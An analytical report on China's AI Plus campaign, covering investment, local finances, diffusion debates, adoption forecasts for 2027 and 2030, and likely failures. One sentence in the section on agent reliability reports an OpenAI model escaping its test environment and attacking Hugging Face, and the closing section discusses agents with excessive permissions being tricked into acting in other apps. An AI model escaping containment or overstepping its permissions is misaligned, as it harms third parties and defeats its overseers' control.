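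| 2024 | 510 | $8.6 billion | $17 million |
| 2025, to early September | 507 | $5.7 billion | $11 million |

Singer's $4.7 billion probably covers all venture capital. Chinese AI companies raised only about $2 billion in an average quarter of 2024, so $4.7 billion could not have been a ten-year low for them alone. Investors were making more deals in 2025 but putting much less into each one. AI companies outside China had raised around $100 billion by the same point in the year, so the drop in China did not reflect a worldwide loss of interest in AI.

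Local governments were short of money too. Sheehan described some that had stopped paying staff and contractors and others that were inventing fines to raise cash. He wrote that without money for subsidies, purchases and pilots, AI Plus would offer "a lot of exhortations but no new incentives."

He also worried about trust. Erratic policy between 2018 and 2023 had badly hurt investors and founders, and the Party's friendlier tone since mid-2023 had not restored their trust. For Sheehan this may be the most serious problem, given how much he emphasizes private money.

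Sheehan leaned towards the pessimistic case, but he doubted the campaign's effect more than he doubted AI adoption. He thought China had a decent chance of spreading AI through its economy over five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States. If that happened, he would credit an economic recovery, cheaper ways of integrating AI and the tenacity of Chinese entrepreneurs. A high adoption figure for 2027 would therefore not by itself prove him wrong.

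### Money and trust since September 2025

The premise about investment has weakened the most. In 2018, Paul Triolo thought the government was benefiting from a private boom. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's new five-year plan published in March, he described a busy market for share sales. The chip designers Moore Threads and Biren and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax had all gone public in Shanghai or Hong Kong within a few months. Some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 percent, and loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

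The state also buys shares itself. In an April 2026 working paper, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire count more than 2,000 government guidance funds investing in favoured industries such as chips and robots, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*.

This money differs from the venture capital that built the internet platforms. Banks expect repayment, so they are a poor source of funds for a start-up that may lose money for years. The companies whose stock-market listings Triolo named make chips or models. Sheehan had been worried about specialist start-ups that would fit AI into a particular factory or hospital, and a chip designer's share sale does not pay for that work. Total venture funding for 2026 would be a better test, but none of these figures measures it.

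Trust is harder to judge. Investors can now sell their shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, which accepts companies that have never made a profit. But Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that share prices on the STAR Market were well below those abroad and that Beijing was reluctant to let leading companies list overseas. They reported this in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July.

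In April 2026 the Chinese government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Potential investors in agent start-ups could see that Beijing might veto the most profitable sale. But Graylin and colleagues heard that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered, so Manus's investors may have done well anyway.

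### Local budgets and local incentives

The pessimists' premise about local budgets has held up. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, July 2026) still mentions a general drying up of government revenue and refers readers to Sheehan's 2025 essay without revising it. Chen and Rithmire also describe fiscal strain from overinvestment in industry.

Local governments have adapted by offering low-cost help. Graylin and colleagues list office space, fast-tracked logistics, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders. People at the conference often described that access as the most valuable item. This supports Sheehan's argument that a plan can be useful by giving officials permission to act.

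His prediction that rich cities would lead also looks right. In *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)*, the newsletter afraw (2026) repeats a friend's view that the real equivalents of Silicon Valley's top venture firms are the city governments of Shanghai, Beijing and Hangzhou, though its writer admits to being a little provocative. But Chen and Rithmire found that AI deployment was still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, so there is little sign yet that private firms are spreading it across the country.

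Smaller places can still take part when a project suits them. The city government of Liuzhou, in the southern region of Guangxi, invested 200 million yuan in the Shenzhen robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

That is fast, and it supports the argument about having developers close to factories. But the number of robots built does not show how many are doing useful work. Unitree, another leading robot maker, is trying to automate its own assembly but still does about 80 percent of it by hand, which is enough for its current output. If a robot company can get by with manual assembly for now, many ordinary manufacturers probably can too.

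Officials also have a reason to hold back on agents. Graylin and colleagues report that local leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. An agent that replaces clerks may count as innovation, but it eliminates jobs and could cause unrest. Fewer officials faced this conflict under Internet Plus, because delivery and ride-hailing platforms created a lot of work.

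Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, written around the turn of the year, keeps his earlier doubts about venture capital, local waste and technical obstacles. But it gives more space than before to the possibility that the plan will succeed too well, with AI spreading faster than the government can deal with the disruption, especially among graduates looking for work.

### What domestic users pay

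Once a delivery or ride-hailing platform has enough users, it can make money by taking a share of every order. Chinese AI companies have found it harder to make money from their users. Graylin and colleagues report that text models and general assistants earn little in China. Video generation is the exception, and a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad.

Low prices do help adoption. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a cycle in which Chinese labs publish their models and charge little, more people use and improve them, and the improvements attract more users. Developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Luong's evidence is mostly about developers worldwide, but a free assistant could also spread through Chinese households much as payment apps did.

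Even if the model is free, someone has to pay the engineers who connect an agent to a hospital's records, and few suppliers will want the job if customers expect AI to cost almost nothing. The wider economy makes this worse. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, blame a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. A factory whose prices fall every year has a strong reason to cut costs but less cash for software that might do so.

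This premise therefore weakens the optimistic case for firms and strengthens it for individuals. It also makes a repeat of the 2015 subsidy wars plausible, since companies that cannot charge for assistants may compete for users in the hope of charging later.

### Joining an app and adopting an agent

Singer pointed out that when mobile payments and food delivery took off, the core technology already worked, and companies needed capital mainly to attract users and build delivery networks. A hospital, in contrast, needs months or years of development to fit ChatGPT to its medical work, its existing systems and the rules it has to follow. Sheehan made a similar argument about factories and offices, and added that state-owned companies, which Beijing can most easily order to adopt AI, are not known for technical talent. For example, they rushed to install DeepSeek, but there were few signs of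 regular use.

A restaurant owner can join a delivery platform by uploading a menu and accepting orders, while the kitchen works as before. An agent that buys the ingredients needs data on what is in the fridge, what each supplier charges and how many customers to expect, as well as permission to spend money. The owner also has to decide who checks the orders and who pays if the agent buys ten times the amount needed.

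Better models remove some of these obstacles. An agent that can read photographed invoices and suppliers' messages does not need the restaurant to keep tidy records, and one that can operate ordinary software does not need a special connection to each system. But the owner still has to set a spending limit and accept the risk of mistakes.

Agents have improved roughly as METR's trend predicted. In Synced's version of the trend, agents could complete many month-long tasks by the end of 2028. If task length doubles every seven months and a working month is 160 hours, that implies tasks of about three hours in August 2025 and 15 hours, or about two working days, in December 2026. The best agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

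These lengths are for tasks that an agent completes about half the time. An agent that fails half its tasks is too unreliable to order prawns, but reliability on shorter tasks rises as these lengths increase. Agents should now succeed much more often at a three-hour task that they completed about half the time in August 2025. Chinese firms can get most of this improvement cheaply, because the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to two or three months by 2026, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

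METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program can often check the result. Errors are harder to catch in other work, and in November 2026 Zhong Xinlong still listed reliability on long tasks among the obstacles. More capable agents can also cause more harm. Triolo mentions an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A hospital manager who read about that would want tighter controls before connecting an agent to patient records.

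The claim that AI is hard to integrate is therefore weaker now than it was in September 2025. It has weakened most for tasks where the agent works with files and software and someone can easily check the result, and least where an organisation has to change who is responsible for what.

The optimists' premise about data has a similar limit. Graylin and colleagues describe a company with free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year, which should help it train medical models. But an agent in a particular hospital needs that hospital's own current records, which a national collection of training data does not provide.

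### Whether China spreads technology more slowly than it invents it

Jeffrey Ding doubted China's ability to spread new technologies well before AI Plus. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them across many kinds of production. He argues that China is weaker at diffusion, and that diffusion matters more than innovation for general-purpose technologies. As evidence, he cites the limited adoption of earlier information technologies and regulatory obstacles.

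Ding told a US Senate committee much the same in September 2023. He still held that view in May 2026, when he wrote in the ChinAI article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who contributed to the DigiChina forum, cites rates of roughly 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. She blames the gap on state-owned companies and government agencies, which for years ran their own servers by default. That habit will also be an obstacle for AI agents that run in the cloud.

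Ding expects AI to spread slowly in every country. His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to spread, and he thinks AI may have its main effect on national power ten or more years from now. On that timetable, 2027 and 2030 are both far too early for deep integration, whatever the penetration rate.

The main objection is that AI might speed up its own adoption, because agents can write the software that connects them to a company's systems. Ding answers with an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the agents' working environment and feedback. The example shows that even the company that makes the agents had to reorganise its work, but not that reorganising takes decades. Three engineers can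 also change their habits much faster than a ministry can.

Sheehan disagrees with Ding about the past. He thinks China has done "a pretty amazing job" of spreading technology over the last 20 years, from factory upgrades to Internet Plus and early AI, and he sees the present economy as the problem. He has begun to suspect that China's technology boom of the 2010s was as much a product of the wider economic boom as a cause of it. If so, the Internet Plus record makes the campaign method look more effective than it is, because it comes from years when almost any method would have had funding.

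The official counts partly support both Sheehan and Ding. Online shopping and payment spread quickly, as Sheehan would expect, while industrial internet platforms spread slowly, as Ding would. Ding's evidence is more relevant to agents inside companies, because firms must build them into their work, as they must with cloud computing and industrial platforms. Payment apps are a better guide for assistants on phones.

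### Targets as signals

A third group doubts that the percentages were ever meant as a forecast. In early 2026, Rebecca Arcesati, who writes for the German research institute MERICS, called the 70 and 90 percent figures aspirational in *China's next five-year bet on AI*. She agreed with observers who see them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, while sector and provincial plans supply the detail. Sheehan had come close to this view when he called the targets "gestural."

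If that is right, Singer's headline was aimed at a promise nobody had made, and missing 70 percent in 2027 would not mean the campaign had failed. This reading would also explain why no ministry rushed to define the rate, but it does not fully explain why Chongqing copied the 90 percent target into its own plan or why the NDRC has published a penetration figure.

Chinese leaders also return to old targets when the results are good. In his July 2026 speech, Xi valued the core industries of the "smart economy" at no less than 1 trillion yuan. Sheehan noted that the 2017 AI plan had aimed for a core AI industry of 400 billion yuan by 2025, so Xi's figure would be more than double the goal if the two labels cover the same companies. Officials can later present a target that was first set as a signal as an achievement, particularly if they choose how to measure it.

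The signal view makes the campaign hard to fault, because no adoption rate could count against it. Arcesati avoids this problem by suggesting a test of whether output per worker rises in each industry, which she thinks would be more telling than the number of robots deployed. Output per worker would be slow to measure and affected by much besides AI, but a company could not raise it by renaming old software.

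## A forecast for 2027 and 2030, and the failures to watch for

Officials will have to report in some form on the State Council's percentages in 2028 and again in 2031, whether the Council meant them as promises or as signals. The outcomes of earlier Chinese technology targets are the best starting point for predicting what officials will report and what firms will actually be doing.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this method, now called reference-class forecasting, in the 1970s. They had noticed that planners rely too much on the details of their own project. If officials met six of ten similar targets, the first estimate for a new one is 60 percent, before any adjustment for what is different this time. The method's weakness is that the estimate depends on which targets count as similar. Comparing AI agents with electric cars gives a higher first estimate than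 comparing them with computer chips.

### How earlier targets turned out

In 2020 the State Council set a target for electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, to make up about 20 percent of new-car sales by 2025. They passed 25 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. The United States Studies Centre lists electric vehicles among the clearest successes of Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that, like Internet Plus, dates from 2015. But China had missed an earlier target for these cars. A 2009 plan called for "new energy" cars to reach about 5 percent of passenger-car sales by 2011, and the actual share was well under 1 percent.

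The United States Studies Centre calls the record on chips mixed. Made in China 2025 set targets for domestic sources to supply 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, and analysts usually apply these figures to chips. The research company IC Insights estimated that factories in China met about 16 percent of the country's chip demand in 2020. Many of those factories belonged to foreign companies, and Chinese-owned ones met only about 6 percent. Both figures are far below 40 percent, but the choice between them could have decided whether China met a lower target.

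The cloud target was for a million more firms to use cloud services by 2020. That was only a few percent of China's tens of millions of companies, and even the lightest use would have counted. The table adds five targets from the official record of Internet Plus and its follow-up plans.

| Target | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars about 20% of new-car sales | 2025 | Over 40% in 2024 | Met early |
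| 40% of chips from domestic sources | 2020 | About 16% | Missed |
| A million more firms on the cloud | 2020 | No national count found | Met by definition, at best |
| Online retail of about 10 trillion yuan | 2020 | 11.8 trillion | Met |
| All e-commerce, 38 to 43.8 trillion yuan | 2020 | 37.2 trillion | Missed |
| Online retail of 17 trillion yuan | 2025 | 15.97 trillion | Missed |
| 5G and gigabit broadband goals | 2025 | Reached early, by the official count | Met |
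| Industrial platforms used by 45% of firms | 2025 | No confirmed rate | Unclear |

Of the six targets with a clear outcome, China met three and missed three, so a first estimate of its chance of meeting a target is about 50 percent. This estimate is rough because changing one verdict would move it by 17 points and the sample isn't random. People remember the chip target, for example, largely because China missed it by so much.

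The pattern within the table is more useful than the average. China did well where people could buy a finished product or state-owned companies could build a network, and worse where companies had to change how they traded or the technology was out of reach. Online retail beat its target in 2020 but missed the next one after growth slowed, so it is risky to project any technology's fast years forward.

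Officials can also declare a whole plan a success. In March 2026 the NDRC told the legislature, in *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告*, that China had achieved its main goals for 2025 and successfully completed the five-year plan. The missed online retail target fell within that period. A shortfall on one indicator is therefore unlikely to stop officials from calling AI Plus a success.

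### Projecting from two survey points

Only Shaqiu provides two Chinese figures for agents in firms, 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 and 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. If the second figure describes the middle of 2026, the two are 18 months apart, and the end of 2027 is another 18 months later.

If adoption keeps rising by 23 points every 18 months, it will reach about 63 percent at the end of 2027. That rate can't continue past the spring of 2030, when adoption would exceed 100 percent.

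New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a ceiling. In the simplest version, the odds of adoption grow by the same factor each period. The odds are the share of firms that have adopted divided by the share that will adopt eventually but haven't yet.

Suppose every firm will eventually use agents, so the ceiling is 100 percent. The calculation then goes as follows:

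1. At the end of 2024 the odds were 17.3 / 82.7, or 0.209.
2. In mid-2026 they were 40.3 / 59.7, or 0.675, which is 3.23 times higher.
3. At the end of 2027 they should be 0.675 × 3.23, or 2.18. The share is 2.18 / (1 + 2.18), about 69 percent.
4. The end of 2030 is two more steps of 18 months. The odds are 2.18 × 3.23 × 3.23, or 22.7, and the share is about 96 percent.

If a fifth of firms never find a use for agents, the ceiling on adoption is 80 percent. The starting odds become 17.3 / 62.7 and 40.3 / 39.7, and the factor rises to 3.68. The forecast is then about 63 percent at the end of 2027 and 78 percent at the end of 2030. The table adds a third case, in which half of firms never adopt agents.

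| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48% | 63% | Over 100% |
| S-curve, 100% ceiling | 50% | 69% | 96% |
| S-curve, 80% ceiling | 49% | 63% | 78% |
| S-curve, 50% ceiling | 45% | 49% | 50% |

All four lines pass exactly through both of Shaqiu's figures, so the survey gives no reason to prefer one. The assumed ceiling determines whether the forecast shows China passing 90 percent in 2030 or never getting past half. Another survey at the end of 2026 wouldn't show which ceiling is right either, because the four predictions for that date are within five points of each other.

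The other inputs are also uncertain. If Shaqiu did its fieldwork around the end of March 2026, the curve with a 100 percent ceiling gives 78 percent at the end of 2027 instead of 69. Even with 500 randomly chosen firms in each survey, sampling error alone would leave a range of about 59 to 77 percent.

The definition matters most. Economic Daily put the official share of larger manufacturers that use large models at 10.6 percent for September 2026. If that share grew along the same S-curve with a 100 percent ceiling, it would reach only about 24 percent at the end of 2027 and 77 percent at the end of 2030. The gap between 24 and 69 percent comes entirely from the starting figure.

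### A test of the method on people

A forecaster can test this kind of projection with CNNIC's counts of generative AI users by fitting the curve to earlier counts and checking it against a later one. The share of the population using generative AI was 17.7 percent in December 2024 and 42.8 percent in December 2025, close to Shaqiu's figures for firms. The share had passed 50 percent by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

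A forecaster who had fitted the same S-curve to the two December counts would have expected about 58 percent by June with a ceiling of 100 percent, or 56 percent with a ceiling of 80. The actual figure was probably just over 50, since 700 million people are almost exactly half the population. The projection was therefore six to eight points too high after six months, and the error would have grown. CNNIC's June 2025 count of 36.5 percent was an early sign of the slowdown, because about three-quarters of that year's growth had come in the first half. Enthusiasts adopt a new tool first, and the people who remain are older, less interested or not online. Adoption by firms may well slow in the same way.

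At the pace of the first half of 2026, generative AI would reach between 67 and 71 percent of the population at the end of 2027. That is close to the official target, but the figure includes anyone who used such a service even once in six months. A monthly count is much lower. AI apps had 499 million monthly active users in the first half of 2026, Xinhua reported, or about 36 percent of the population.

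### Counting agents rather than firms

TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) reports that China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and could have 197 million in 2030. Steady growth between those figures would be about 2.5 times a year, which implies roughly 12.4 million agents in 2027. IDC gives the same global total for 2030, 2.216 billion, so the estimates probably come from the same forecasters.

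These numbers are hard to reconcile with Shaqiu's. China has about 60 million registered companies, and 40.3 percent of them would be 24 million, nearly five times the number of active agents. Many firms with agents also have more than one; ZTE's Nanjing factory alone has more than 80. Shaqiu must have surveyed a much narrower group of companies or used a much looser definition of an agent, and quite possibly did both.

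If the agent projection is right, 70 percent of registered companies cannot have an active agent by 2027, because 12.4 million agents would reach only about a fifth of them even if each belonged to a different company. The 197 million agents projected for 2030 would be enough for three per company. But if companies that use agents had 80 each, as ZTE does, only 2.5 million companies, or 4 percent, would have any. The number of agents could therefore grow very fast while most small firms had none.

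Spending estimates also support this. iResearch, a Chinese research company, estimated in *2026年中国企业级 AI Agent 发展洞察报告* (2026) that Chinese companies spent 5.59 billion yuan on agent platforms, applications and related services in 2025, and expected that to grow by 70.9 percent a year. At that rate, they would spend about 16 billion yuan in 2027. Divided among half of all registered companies, that is roughly 540 yuan each, or about $80, which is enough for a subscription but not for an engineer to connect an agent to the company's stock records. If only larger companies are counted, the amount per company is much higher.

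### The case for a higher forecast

AI forecasts have often been too low. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The actual score was about 50 percent. Forecasts based on what AI agents could do in early 2025 would also have been too low. The electric-car target was too low by a factor of two.

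Surveys also show adoption growing fast. In a global survey by the Boston Consulting Group, the share of respondents whose organisation had built agents into its workflows rose from 13 to 30 percent in a year, according to Economic Information Daily's *智能体深度入局 企业加速拥抱人机协同* (2026). That is faster than Shaqiu's growth rate. Handing tasks to agents also keeps getting easier. For example, the Mengniu employee who built a cattle diagnosis tool had no programming experience.

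But the forecasts that failed most clearly were about what models can do, not how quickly firms reorganise around them. Firms' use of earlier technologies, from cloud computing to industrial platforms, grew slowly. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Only 12 percent said their organisation was scaling up agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. These organisations could all buy much the same models, so the differences come mostly from how easily agents fit into each kind of work.

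Past forecasts have tended to be too low, which is a good reason to allow for surprises in 2030, when agents will be far more capable than they are now. It's a weaker reason to expect a surprise by the end of 2027, because a factory has only about 13 months until then to choose a supplier, connect its systems and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

### Three probabilities

The probabilities here are the author's judgements, informed by the projections but not calculated from them. They cover three events that people often treat as one.

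The first is that, within a year of the deadline, a central government body says publicly that China has reached the target or publishes a rate above the target for smart devices and agents. The second is that more than half of firms with at least ten employees use an agent, as the regulators define it, for any purpose. The third is that more than half of these firms use agents every week in core work, meaning the work that produces what the firm sells.

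| Event | 2027 target or end of 2027 | 2030 target or end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials declare the target met | 75% | 80% |
| Most firms use agents at all | 30% | 75% |
| Most firms use agents in core work | 3% | 25% |

The chance of an official declaration is well above the 50 percent that the reference class suggests, because officials can still choose what to count. The NDRC has already published a rate above 80 percent for AI in key industries. Officials could also get a high figure from devices. *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (Global Times, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026. People in China buy roughly 300 million phones a year, so if most of the smart devices were phones and few were exported, AI phones may already be close to half of new phones sold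 there.

Phone makers are also putting agents on their handsets. In September 2026 Alibaba launched a package that lets them add an agent that can work across several apps, and in December it agreed to jointly develop personal agents with the phone maker OPPO, Global Times reported. A ministry could reasonably count every such phone as both a smart terminal and an agent.

Most of the remaining 25 percent is the chance that officials stop mentioning the 70 percent figure and report on factories, standards and revenue instead. There is perhaps a 5 percent chance that they openly admit China missed the target. If the NDRC's promised classification of AI uses led to a national sample survey, the chance that officials declare the target met would fall to around 40 percent, because the ministry would have to publish a figure it hadn't chosen.

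The 30 percent for firms is a compromise between Shaqiu's trend, which passes 50 percent around the end of 2026, and the official rates for larger manufacturers, which have barely moved. Some surveys already show adoption above 50 percent. Economic Information Daily cites one in which 59.7 percent of companies used "digital employees" to some degree. Only 13.4 percent had given them formal posts and performance targets, or about 8 percent if that figure covers only the firms using them. In a KPMG survey, 81 percent of Chinese respondents had deployed agents in their technology or IT departments. These samples probably lean towards large companies that already buy technology.

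Use in core work is a much stricter test. According to iResearch, 83.7 percent of agents in Chinese companies give only general assistance, and 16.3 percent do specialised work. *突出赋能应用 “人工智能+”向纵深推进* (2026), from the business newspaper 中国商报, reports that nearly half of AI Plus applications have stayed at the pilot stage. The 3 percent forecast for 2027 allows for the possibility that agents become reliable enough that year for suppliers to install them with almost no help. The 25 percent forecast for 2030 is high by the standards of earlier business technologies, and it is the figure most influenced by the record of AI forecasts proving too low.

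If the first two events are roughly independent, there is slightly more than an even chance that officials declare the 2027 target met while most firms still have no agent. That outcome would resemble the "full coverage" officials announced for the industrial internet.

### Where the money and effort are likely to go wrong

There is already more evidence of idle computing capacity than of any other failure. China's AI computing capacity was 1,590 exaflops (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), and 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). Capacity grew by about 37 percent in roughly six months, so use had to grow as fast to keep the average centre as full as before. National demand may well have grown that fast,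 but demand at a county centre with little-known chips and no software support probably didn't, for the same reasons that had already left such centres empty.

Relabelling will be hardest to avoid where a plan sets a target number of agents. Besides the 1,000 industrial agents due by 2027, the plan for the software industry calls for 100 flagship agent applications by 2028 and AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). Officials who need a hundred examples by a deadline have little reason to reject an old automation tool with a new name. The industry ministry has also published a list of more than 1,000 valuable uses of AI in 20 sectors, which experts told 中国商报 would help companies avoid paying for the same experiments. It could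 do that, but it could also lead suppliers to describe their existing products in the ministry's words.

Usage quotas are most likely in government offices and state-owned companies, where managers can order staff to open a program. Regulators have banned installation quotas for government apps but may not apply the ban to agents. A heavily used agent looks useful in a report, especially if an office measures progress by the number of questions asked or the amount of text processed, both of which staff can increase without getting any work done.

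The market for agents is small for the number of companies pursuing it. China had more than 6,600 AI companies in mid-2026. If they had shared the 5.59 billion yuan that companies spent on agents in 2025, each would have received about 850,000 yuan, less than a small team of engineers costs for a year. Most of these companies don't sell agents, but many that do will depend on investors, local subsidies or the government's 60 billion yuan AI industry fund. An agent needs updates whenever the model or the software around it changes, so when a supplier closes, a hospital or factory could be left with a system that nobody maintains. When P2P lending and bike-sharing platforms failed, users lost money that the platforms were holding. Customers of a failed agent supplier could also lose control of their data.

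Excessive permissions are a newer risk, because Internet Plus platforms mostly waited for a person to press a button. Xinhua reports that an assistant on a phone from the Chinese maker Nubia can book a ride home when its owner mentions the time. It works out the destination, opens a ride-hailing service and chooses the car and route. To do this it must be able to act in other companies' apps, and a thief who tricked it could act in them too. China's national vulnerability database recorded 82 flaws in the agent OpenClaw between January and 9 March 2026, according to IDC, which also warned that OpenClaw could store sensitive information unencrypted and that its permissions could get out of control. IDC advises users to give it as few permissions as possible and require a second confirmation for dangerous commands. IDC, which sells advice on such problems, also predicts that by 2030 poor control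 of agents will cause a high-profile disruption at 15 percent of China's 500 largest companies.

Idle centres and relabelled software are almost certain, since both already exist, but it is unclear how much money will go into them. Serious harm from an agent with too much access is less certain in any one year, but it is the failure that could stop the campaign. A single theft from millions of phone users would probably bring sudden restrictions like those that ended P2P lending.

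| Failure | How it happens | Likeliest place | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | Localities build centres for the investment figures before they have customers | Small centres in western and poorer counties, with chips that few models support | New tenders that name no customers, and prices below running costs |
| Relabelled software | Suppliers rename automation tools, and officials accept them to fill a list | Industrial and software showcases, and small firms buying their first "agent" | Counts of agents rise while spending on models stays flat |
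| Quota-driven use | Managers rank offices by logins or questions asked | District governments and state-owned companies | Use jumps before inspections and falls afterwards |
| Subsidised vendors that fold | Suppliers sell below cost until investors or local governments stop paying | Start-ups in cities that offer computing vouchers and free offices | Long contracts at very low prices, late updates and unpaid staff |
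| Agents with excessive permissions | Users let an agent pay, delete or send data without approval | Phone assistants that operate other apps, and small firms without security staff | Agents running on administrator accounts, and a rise in reported flaws or disputed payments |
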